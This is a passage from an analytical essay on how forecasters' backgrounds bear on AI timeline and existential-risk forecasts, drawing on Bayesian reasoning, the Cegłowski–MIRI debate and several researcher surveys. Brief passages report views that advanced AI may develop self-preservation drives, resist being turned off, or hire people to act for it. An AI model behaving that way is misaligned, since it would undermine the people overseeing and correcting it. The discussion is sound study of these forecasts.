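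Some philosophers think the same evidence can support more than one reasonable opinion. Gideon Rosen's examples include a divided jury and scientists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Two AI researchers might likewise read the same papers and reasonably forecast dates decades apart, because one gives more weight to long trends and the other to known obstacles. Vavova replies that people can fall short of their own standards through bias or wishful thinking, and that learning what influenced a belief may be evidence that this has happened. A reader of the two forecasts also has a practical reason to ask whether either researcher tends to be right, because two equally reasonable people can differ greatly in accuracy.

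Not everyone accepts that evidence of unreliability should change a person's mind. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* discusses a pilot who is 50% confident that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She reads the dials, works it out and becomes confident that she does. Ground control then warns her that she has been short of oxygen, and that pilots in this state judge such evidence no better than chance. In fact, her oxygen is fine and she has read the dials correctly. Vavova and others think she should go back to 50%, but White and the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, among others, argue against this.

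Before take-off, the pilot would have said that the dials would show how likely she was to reach Los Angeles, whatever the state of her brain. If she sticks to the plan that looked most accurate then, she should ignore the warning, which seems reckless. But if she follows the warning, she abandons the usual mathematical rule for learning from evidence.

Srinivasan thinks a person with a fortunate background may be right to trust it, even if they cannot prove it was fortunate. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), she also suggests that an idea's history may be more useful for understanding the idea's effects than for deciding whether to believe it. Robert Geraci's work on religion and robotics is mostly this kind of history.

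Both sides agree that an influence gives someone no reason to change their mind if it leaves their judgement as reliable as before. They disagree about whether a person who has in fact reasoned well must revise their view when given evidence that they reasoned badly. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning of an irrelevant influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Searching harder for evidence against the belief would be a sensible response.

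The dispute matters most to forecasters questioning their own judgement. People who rely on somebody else's forecast are in a simpler position, because they can treat the forecaster like a thermometer and ask how often the forecaster is right. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* allows that ordinary probability theory handles an unreliable thermometer or an unreliable friend without the difficulties the pilot's case raises.

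### What a debunking argument about a forecast must show

In a debunking argument, a belief loses its support because its cause has no connection with the truth. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out the standard form in his 2011 paper on morality, *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. The first premise is that a certain process explains why someone holds a belief, and the second is that this process is "off-track", meaning that it does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, though it may still be true.

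To debunk a forecast, a critic first has to show that the alleged influence is real. Pointing out that an AI researcher owns shares in an AI company isn't enough, because the researcher might have made the same forecast without them. A comparison with similar researchers who own no shares would be better evidence, as would a forecast that changed when a researcher's finances did.

The critic must also show that the influence doesn't track the truth. One test is whether the forecast would have been the same if the evidence had been different. A chief executive who is raising money has a reason to predict AGI soon whether or not it is coming soon. Early access to unreleased models may also lead an employee to predict AGI soon, but mainly if the models are good.

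Finally, the critic must show that nothing else supports the forecast. Pollock's rule is that a conclusion stands as long as one argument for it survives. Someone might expect AGI by 2030 partly because a company chief predicted it and partly because measurements show AI systems have been improving quickly. Discrediting the chief removes the first reason, but the measurements support the forecast as much as they did before.

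Critics of AI forecasts have usually focused on showing that an influence is plausible, as Geraci does with his parallels to apocalyptic texts and Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres do with their history of transhumanism. It takes different work to show that the influence doesn't track the truth, or that the forecast has no other support.

### A worked example

Critics may partly succeed, for example by showing that a forecaster is biased some of the time. A reader can then use simple probability to work out how much confidence to lose in the forecast.

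Suppose a reader thinks an event, such as HLMI arriving by a certain date, has a 20% chance of happening. An unbiased forecaster says "yes" with probability 0.8 if the event is going to happen and 0.2 if it is not. A "yes" is therefore four times as probable if the event is going to happen, so the likelihood ratio is 4. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives 4 to 4, so the reader's confidence should rise to 50%.

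Now suppose the forecaster's background makes him say "yes" half the time regardless of the evidence, and he judges as well as before the other half. If the event is coming, he says "yes" with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9. If it isn't, he says "yes" with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, the odds become 1.5 to 4, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 27%.

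The same method gives the other results in this table. All of them start from 20%.

| Who says "yes" | Probability if the event is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unbiased forecaster | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 50% |
| One forecaster biased towards "yes" half the time | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 27% |
| One forecaster who always says "yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
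| Two independent unbiased forecasters | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 80% |
| Two forecasters, each with a separate bias towards "yes" | 0.81 | 0.36 | 2.25 | 36% |
| Two forecasters who share one bias towards "yes" | 0.82 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 28% |
| Ten forecasters who share one bias towards "yes" | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 22% |
| One forecaster biased towards "no" half the time | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 50% |

A reader who had trusted the forecaster completely and then learned about the bias would drop from 50% to 27%. This is a large drop, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because 27% is still slightly above the reader's 20% confidence before hearing any forecast. Learning that the forecaster says "yes" every time would only return the reader to 20%. Confidence would fall below 20% only if the forecaster said "yes" more often when the event was not coming than when it was, which is a much stronger accusation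 than bias.

Agreement between independent forecasters is strong evidence, but it adds very little when they share a bias. Suppose the bias makes both forecasters say "yes" half the time, and otherwise each is independently right 80% of the time. If the event is coming, they both say "yes" with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.64) = 0.82, and if it isn't, with probability 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.04) = 0.52. The second forecaster's "yes" adds about one percentage point to the reader's confidence.

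More surprisingly, ten forecasters who share the bias and agree should persuade the reader less than one does. If ten unbiased forecasters were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, all ten would predict a coming event only about one time in nine. When all ten say "yes", the most likely explanation is that they would have said it whether or not the event was coming. Real forecasters' errors overlap even without bias, so the effect would be weaker in practice, but it is a reason to be wary of unanimity in a close community.

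A biased forecaster's prediction can also be as informative as an unbiased one's if it goes against the bias. A forecaster who leans towards "no" says "yes" only when following the evidence, so the "yes" keeps its full likelihood ratio of 4. A "no" from a forecaster who leans towards "yes" should reduce the reader's confidence to about 6%, just as an unbiased forecaster's "no" would. If a company chief with shares to sell says that AI progress has stalled, the shares are no reason to doubt the claim.

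Readers usually don't know whether a forecaster is biased, just as the volunteer didn't know whether the video had affected her. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that he is biased towards "yes" half the time and a 50% chance that he isn't biased at all. A "yes" should then raise their confidence to about 35%. Readers with good reason to suspect bias should therefore give a forecast less weight, even if nobody has proved the bias.

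All these figures are invented, and the results depend on how good the forecaster was to begin with. Nobody knows how likely a machine-learning researcher is to say "yes" to HLMI by 2042 if it won't arrive by then. A reader who reached the starting figure of 20% after ten years of reading the same forecasters has also already counted their opinions once. If those forecasters were biased all along, the reader should reconsider the 20% as well as discount their latest forecast.

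### Cegłowski's inside and outside arguments

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued in *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) that the character of a movement could be a reason to reject its arguments. He was disputing Nick Bostrom's argument that a self-improving machine might destroy humanity, and first presented the piece as a talk at a conference in Zagreb that October.

Cegłowski asked his audience to imagine visitors in robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. Taking the inside view means examining their reasons, and after an hour the visitors might have an answer to everything and completely convince the listener. But the listener can also take the outside view, notice that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and conclude that this is a cult, however good the reasons sound.

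Cegłowski gave eleven inside and eleven outside arguments against Bostrom. One of the inside arguments was that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not talk a cat into a cat carrier, so a machine without a body might have as much trouble controlling people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered that a machine with an internet connection could hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier. Anyone can judge this exchange without knowing who made either argument.

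We can also test an inside argument against later events. Cegłowski said that neural networks contained nothing a machine could keep adjusting to improve itself, apart from retraining on more data. AI systems now write much of the software at the companies that build them, so they help improve their successors. People still do much of this work, but Cegłowski's argument looks weaker than it did in 2016.

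Most of his outside arguments are about the effects of believing in superintelligence. He introduced them by asking what kind of person the belief turns someone into. He thought it encouraged rich men to see themselves as Batman, programmers to collect everybody's data and investors to seek power before a machine could. He may have been right about these effects, but they aren't evidence about what machines will do.

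Three of the outside arguments do bear on whether to trust the believers. Cegłowski said that the idea is hard to uproot because it appeals to religious instincts, that no experiment could test it, and that enthusiasts give one another more credit for more outlandish ideas. He called it "string theory for computer programmers". The claim about credit would be the most serious if true, because a community that rewards outlandish ideas will tend to produce outlandish forecasts whatever the evidence. MIRI disputed that claim, saying that researchers engage more with Bostrom's careful arguments than with Ray Kurzweil's bolder ones, but neither side offered a count to support its position.

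MIRI agreed that people should consider signs that an idea comes from cranks. But it argued that they should give those signs much less weight once they have heard the arguments, because "argument screens off evidence from authority". Someone who wants to know whether it is raining might check whether passers-by have umbrellas, but would learn nothing more from the umbrellas after going outside and getting wet.

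MIRI also complained that an attack on the speaker works as well against true claims as against false ones. Someone can mock a clown who says that two and two make four as easily as one who says they make five, but showing that a claim implies that zero equals one works only against the clown who is wrong. In terms of the worked example, mockery therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

The UFO example is unfair to the outside view, because most predictions of a UFO landing are false, which is a good reason to start with very low confidence in the next one. MIRI's better example is Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose new wheat varieties helped prevent famine. If he had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone going by how such predictions usually turn out would have dismissed him. People who take the outside view are right to demand strong evidence from someone like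 that, but wrong if they won't accept any.

### Forecasts on authority and arguments that people can check

A forecaster's background matters to the extent that readers rely on the forecaster's judgment. They rely on it entirely when a survey respondent gives only a date, and much less when Chalmers sets out his premises.

Many forecasts rest partly on argument and partly on the forecaster's authority. A forecaster may publish figures for the growth of computing power, which anyone can compare with other records, and then predict that the growth will continue until 2030. The forecaster's background gives readers little reason to doubt the figures, since a biased person can copy a number correctly and a rival can catch an error, but it gives them more reason to doubt the prediction.

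A claim's origin can also be a reason to suspect that the forecaster left out evidence. Suppose a reader gives an event a 20% chance, and there are ten pieces of evidence about it, five that each double the odds and five that each halve them. Together they cancel out and leave the reader at 20%. A forecaster who presents only the five favourable ones will move the reader to 89% without saying anything false, and checking those five would not reveal the omission. Criticism of AI forecasters' psychology is probably most useful here, because enthusiasm can stop people from looking for the best arguments against their view, however honest they are about the ones they find.

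One objection to the distinction between authority and argument is that very few people can check a technical argument about AI, and most who say the arguments persuaded them are really trusting whoever made them. If so, that person's background would nearly always matter.

Cegłowski's own experience supports this. He used to drive home at night through Vermont's forests listening to a radio programme about conspiracy theories, and arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He also cited an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who as a young man read one crackpot history after another and found each one convincing. The histories contradicted one another, so they could not all be true, and Alexander concluded that he could not trust his own reaction because he was too easily persuaded.

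A listener who can't reliably spot bad arguments learns very little about whether a claim is true from being convinced of it. Suppose a skilled speaker can persuade him 90% of the time when a claim is true and 80% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, so being persuaded should raise his confidence in the claim from 20% to 22%. An argument can therefore replace trust in the speaker only for listeners who would have noticed if the argument was bad.

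But people who can't check an argument can rely on others to check it. Cegłowski began his talk with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. They had spent years building the bomb and presumably wanted to test it, so anyone who judged the answer by their motives would have had reason to doubt it. Other physicists could follow the calculation, though, and Cegłowski says the laws involved were fairly well understood. A person who knew no physics could have trusted the answer because a competent critic could easily have found any mistake.

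That still involves trust, but the trust depends much less on the character of the person who first made the claim than on whether capable people, including some who wanted to find a mistake, have looked for one. A reader who can't follow Bostrom's argument can still learn that its opponents include computer scientists, and check whether they have found an error that its defenders accept. The same reader should be as careful with the opponents. Cegłowski ended his talk by telling listeners not to let the geniuses of their industry talk them into anything, and that advice also applies to his own talk, which was funny and persuasive.

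Rivals can correct a wrong figure for computing power or find a missing premise, but they can't check the same way whether a trend will continue for another ten years. Both experts and lay readers have to rely on somebody's judgement about that, and they have good reason to ask what influenced it.

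## Do researchers' backgrounds change their forecasts? The survey evidence

The best evidence on whether background affects AI forecasts comes from surveys that have asked machine-learning researchers much the same questions since 2016. The surveys also recorded where respondents took their first degrees, as a rough guide to where they grew up. In each survey, graduates of Asian universities expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner. But the gap was large on some questions and tiny on others, and rewording a question could change the forecast dates by just as much.

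### Where researchers took their first degree

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 authors for their 2016 survey, and 352 (21%) replied. The most striking difference they found was the 44-year gap between the forecasts of Asian and North American graduates. Differences in age or eminence don't explain it. After they adjusted for gender, citations, years in the field and question wording, North American graduates still expected to wait nearly three times as long for HLMI as Asian graduates did, with European graduates in between.

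Some respondents also predicted when machines would be able to do particular jobs better and more cheaply than people, and here the gap between Asian and North American graduates was much less consistent. For truck driving, Asian graduates gave a 50% chance within 10.2 years and North American graduates within 10.6. The figures were 31 and 41 years for surgeons, 10 and 20 for retail salespeople, and 109 and 124 for AI researchers. European graduates gave 80 years for AI researchers, earlier than either group.

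Asian graduates expected a wait that was 4% shorter for truck drivers, 23% shorter for surgeons, 50% shorter for retail salespeople and 59% shorter for HLMI. If studying in Asia simply made people more optimistic about technology, these percentages should have been similar. Companies were already testing self-driving vehicles on public roads in 2016, so people everywhere had concrete evidence about trucks. They had nothing similar for HLMI, which left more room for other influences. That may explain why the two groups agreed about trucks, but not why they differed by a factor of two about retail, where both expected machines fairly soon. Only about a hundred people answered the questions about jobs, so the regional figures are rough.

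In late 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed authors from the same two conferences. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 20% replied, and 296 gave usable forecasts. They used a looser definition of HLMI, under which machines need to outperform the typical paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks. The overall even-odds date was 2060, about the same as in 2016. Asian graduates again expected a shorter wait than North American graduates, by about 40% according to the paper's table of results. (The text says 49%, which is more than the table implies.)

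The text and the table are also inconsistent about how firm this result is. According to the text, region no longer predicted people's dates once the model included citations, workplace, familiarity with AI safety and question wording, and only the wording did. But in the table, the regional effect is as large in the fuller model as in the simpler one and is still statistically significant at the 5% level. The table is probably more reliable, but the result is weak either way. Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their significant results would survive a Holm correction, which applies a stricter test because some variables will look important by chance when a study examines many at once. They ask anyone citing the results to mention this.

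*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger survey of authors from six venues, conducted in October 2023. It received 2,778 responses, 15% of the people it reached. Graduates of Asian universities expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined.

The regional gaps of 44 years in 2016 and 11 years in 2023 are not directly comparable because they involve different groups. The 2016 figure compares Asian graduates with North American graduates, who gave the latest dates of any large group. The 2023 figure combines North Americans with Europeans, and doing the same in 2016 would have narrowed that year's gap. The overall forecast also moved closer, from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023, so an 11-year gap is still large relative to the forecast.

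Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the overall forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. That shift was larger than the gap between Asian graduates' forecasts and everyone else's. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys, and researchers of all backgrounds saw them.

This evidence doesn't establish why forecasts differ by region. Zhang and colleagues note that inferring where people come from by where they earned their first degree can be wrong for up to 20% of them. The cause could be schooling, news coverage, the research topics popular in each place, or which researchers emigrate. Many of the Asian graduates in the 2016 survey had moved abroad, and people who move abroad to study machine learning probably think well of its prospects. If that is the explanation, the gap is partly a selection effect, a pattern produced by who enters a group, and is weaker evidence about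 Asian culture than it seems.

### Career, employer and gender

Neither citations nor length of career predicted HLMI dates in any of the three surveys. The surveys found no sign that older researchers give earlier dates, as they might if they were attached to the methods they have spent their lives on.

Comparing researchers by employer is a rough test of whether money influences forecasts. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in dates between academics and others. In 2023 the median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, was 5% in both academia and industry. Industry researchers were slightly more hopeful about the long-run effects of HLMI, with a median probability of 30% for an outcome that was good on balance, compared with 25% among academics. A critic of the industry would expect a difference in that direction,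 but it is small. "Industry" is also a crude category, because it groups an engineer at a car maker with someone whose savings are in shares of an AI company.

Neither the 2016 nor the 2019 survey found that gender had a significant effect on forecasts of when HLMI will arrive, but they had little chance of finding one because few women responded. Women made up only 5% of the 2016 respondents, compared with 10% of a sample of nonrespondents, and 91% of the 2019 respondents were men. The best estimate from 2019 is that women and people of other genders expected a wait about 30% shorter than men did, but the data are consistent with anything from 59% shorter to 17% longer. These figures neither support nor refute the suspicion that a mostly male field has a distinctive view of the future.

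### How the wording changes the answer

The organisers asked every question about dates in two ways. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. Someone with a settled view should give equivalent answers to both. In 2023, the first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the second group's answers implied 34 years.

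The effect of question wording is the best-established result in the series. The organisers assigned the wording at random, so the two halves of the sample should have had the same mix of regions, ages and opinions, and the wording is the only plausible cause of the difference. The regional gap will always have rival explanations, because nobody can assign people to continents at random.

| Survey | Even-odds date for HLMI, all respondents | How much shorter a wait Asian graduates expected | How much shorter a wait people gave when asked for years rather than probabilities |
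|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 65%, compared with North American graduates | About 30% |
| 2019 | 2060 | About 40%, compared with North American graduates | About 43% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 11 years, compared with all other graduates | 50% |

(The percentages for 2016 and 2019 come from models that adjust for respondents' other characteristics.)

A second change in wording had a larger effect. The organisers asked some people about HLMI, which concerns every *task*, and others about full automation of labour, when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than workers. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but in 2023 they were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour.

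Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents asked about occupations had just considered specific cases such as truck drivers and surgeons, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Some respondents may also have pictured firms actually replacing their workers, although they were asked to consider only what was feasible.

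In 2016, Asian graduates forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in about 30 years and full automation in about 104. Changing the question's wording therefore changed this group's forecast by more than 70 years, compared with a 44-year gap between Asian and North American graduates on HLMI.

Many researchers evidently don't have a date in mind until someone asks them for one, and then work it out from cues in the question. Background could easily influence a judgement this unsettled. But much of the difference between any two respondents may also come from how they read the question, so critics should be slow to attribute it to culture or money when rephrasing the question might remove it.

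### Who joins a group and who answers a survey

In the 2023 survey, 71% of respondents who said they had thought a lot or a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Of those who said they had thought about these effects little or very little, 34% did.

The real gap is probably smaller. In the same paper, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome among people who had thought more is only 5%, which is hard to reconcile with 71% of them going above 10%. The medians from a separate question that asked directly about extinction are probably more reliable. They were 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less.

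Grace and colleagues say it isn't clear how to interpret the difference. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's judgement of it, but people who are already worried are also more likely to think about it. The difference could therefore reflect self-selection, or it could be evidence that the risk looks worse on closer study. The survey can't show which is right, because respondents answered it only once.

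Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is a clear example of a group's views reflecting who joined it. In 2012 and 2013, they sent the same questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Even-odds date (median) | Probability of existential catastrophe (average) |
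|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

Attendees of the AGI conferences made up a fifth of those invited but more than two-fifths of those who answered, and their median date, 2040, was also the median for all respondents. They had gone to those conferences because they already took AGI seriously. Müller and Bostrom describe the difference over catastrophe as one between theoretical and technical groups, but they also say that the vast majority of the attendees did technical work. An existing interest in AGI seems to explain their views on catastrophe better.

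Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, replied that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check whether non-respondents were more sceptical, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 of them to answer. Three did, and their answers gave no sign that non-respondents expected HLMI later. But three answers are too few to settle this, and people as dismissive as Dreyfus were the least likely to respond.

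The most extreme example comes from a March 2026 book talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate of the risk that AI causes extinction or something similar was about 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023.

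Kestin and Soares acknowledge that a talk with that title probably attracted people who were already worried. They had also told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. But a comparison within Harvard suggests that self-selection was important. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 93% of the audience before the talk began.

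The talk also changed some minds. Afterwards the median estimate was about 70%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People seem to absorb views from those around them, as critics of the AI safety community say, but this audience held most of its distinctive opinion before the talk.

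Whether members of a group adopted a belief before or after joining makes little difference to an outsider. If a group consists mainly of people who already held a view, the number of members who hold it is weak evidence for the view, even if each of them reasoned well, because the people who weighed the same evidence and were unpersuaded are outside the group.

### Familiarity and the certainty trough

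Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 researchers, engineers and graduate students to find out how people who worry about AI differ from those who don't. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off a misbehaving system. The other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

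The people who saw AI as a tool knew less about the ideas of AI safety research. About 63% of the sample had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

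Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But concern about AI risk could also lead people to the research, since worried people wrote most of it and are the most likely to read it. Knowing its vocabulary may partly be a sign of belonging to the community that Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues described.

Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions hardly changed. If participants doubted the risks mainly because they didn't know the arguments, the reading might have changed their opinions more, though it took only five minutes.

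The sample is another reason for caution. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge that Field also took part in. The most worried respondents were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning methods, so each cluster knew less about the other's subject.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie offered a different account of how doubt relates to knowledge, based on his study of people involved with nuclear missile guidance. The engineers who built the guidance systems had seen them go wrong and doubted their accuracy. Doubt was lowest among people who were committed to the missiles but did not build the guidance systems, such as managers and users. It was high again among outsiders who distrusted the whole enterprise. On a graph of doubt against distance from the work, the committed people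 are at the bottom of what MacKenzie called a certainty trough.

If AI forecasts follow the same pattern, researchers should be more doubtful than executives and enthusiasts. Their views on their own work fit this. In 2016, graduates of every region expected machines to take longer to replace AI researchers than truck drivers, surgeons or retail salespeople. When asked in the 2023 survey to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics. This may be because researchers know the difficulties of research from daily experience and probably know much less about those of retail sales, but vanity would produce the same answers.

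Other findings fit less well. The safety researchers in Field's sample were more likely than academics or industry staff to think that existing methods could produce AGI, although they work on AI too. The trough also concerns how well an existing machine works, which its builders are well placed to know. Nobody has built HLMI yet, so nobody has an insider's knowledge of its faults.

### Company leaders, economists and skilled forecasters

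The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to compare the forecasts of different kinds of expert, which surveys of AI researchers alone can't do. Every month for three years, the institute asks more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) and 1,400 members of the public for their forecasts. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Asking the same people repeatedly may help to distinguish real changes of mind from noise, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

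The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's April and May 2026 forecasts for AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which experts gave an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20% moves the date by which experts give AGI a 50% chance back to the late 2050s.

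In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. That is earlier than the panel's date, even though HLMI also covers physical work. The panel may be more cautious because its members come from a wider range of professions. Or the wording may again explain the difference, since the panel had to predict what most of its members would agree on, while the researchers only had to say what would be feasible.

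AI experts and superforecasters have also moved closer together. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters and AI experts have different training and presumably different friends, so if background were the main influence on their ratings, the two groups would have little reason to converge.

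The widest gap is between the panel and the heads of AI companies. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that company leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Critics who blame money would predict this gap, and it also fits MacKenzie's trough. But company leaders have both investments to protect and access to unreleased models, and people who expected AGI soon were more likely to found such companies. Comparing group medians can't separate these explanations.

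One widely repeated figure made the panel's answer to the leaders look more direct than it was. Early reports said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked panelists to predict how the panel itself would later classify progress. The average expert was predicting that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", which can't be compared with an executive's forecast of the chance of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after a reader pointed this out, and a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* records the change.

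For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The groups were 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants divided their confidence among three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

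Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the public 41% and superforecasters 45%. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14%, the public 18% and superforecasters 13%. Differences within the groups were far larger. Among people from AI companies and policy institutes, whom Karger and colleagues combined into one group, the middle half of answers for the slow scenario ran from 16.5% to 60%. Someone's profession therefore does little to predict how fast they expect AI to improve.

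Profession mattered more to forecasts of the effects of AI progress. Assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected the American economy to be growing by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, while the AI experts expected 5.3%. The gap could reflect different evidence as easily as different biases, since economists may know more about how slowly new technologies spread and AI experts may know more about how AI differs from earlier ones.

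The samples may not represent the professions well. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147, or 3%, finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. When they gave more weight to under-represented kinds of economist, the results changed little. But weighting by age or continent can't correct for any difference in views between experts who are willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and those who aren't.

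### What the regional gap means for the religious argument

In 2019, North American graduates again gave later dates than Asian graduates, which is slight further evidence against the idea that apocalyptic religion makes researchers expect HLMI soon. Fear of catastrophe is not especially Western either. In 2023, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or something similar was 10% among Asian graduates and 5% among North American and European graduates, though the median answer to a broader question about extremely bad outcomes was 5% everywhere.

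But region is a poor proxy for religion. Many people in South Korea and the Philippines are Christians, and many who study computer science in California are not. Robert Geraci's claim was about a few popular books. The surveys count against the broader claim that living in a Christian culture makes researchers in general expect HLMI early.

Christians might expect HLMI later because they believe in a soul that machines lack. But someone defending the cruder claim this way could attribute early dates to beliefs about the end times and late ones to beliefs about the soul, so we couldn't test the claim with forecast dates.

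Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire provides a more direct test, because respondents also said which lines of research would contribute most to HLMI. One option was whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings into software. Mind uploading would need this technology, and the idea is central to Hans Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's books. Of the people from the AGI conferences, 46% chose it, compared with none of the most-cited authors, yet the two groups' median dates were only ten years apart, at 2040 and 2050. Across all respondents, Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between the research people favoured and the dates they gave, so people who found brain emulation promising apparently didn't expect HLMI much sooner than those who did not. However, thinking that brain emulation will work isn't the same as hoping to live for ever.

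## Do researchers with a given background forecast worse? The track record

In each of three surveys, graduates of Asian universities gave earlier dates for HLMI than other machine-learning researchers did. A reader can't tell from this whose dates to trust, because a bias can make a forecast more accurate.

Suppose that working at an AI company leads people to expect faster progress than their evidence supports, while most outsiders expect too little because they last looked closely at AI years ago. The company's staff would be biased but still closer to the truth, and a reader who discounted their forecasts would make a less accurate one. So a critic who shows that money or upbringing affects forecasts still needs to know how often those forecasts turn out wrong.

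Nobody knows whether researchers with a given background forecast HLMI worse. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration, such as whether things a person calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The available evidence is old predictions whose dates have passed and some recent contests in which people forecast events one to three years ahead.

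### Early predictions

People who appeal to AI's past failures can cite many examples. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would be able to pass for human with 30% of questioners. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, suggested that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the workshop's participants, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could.

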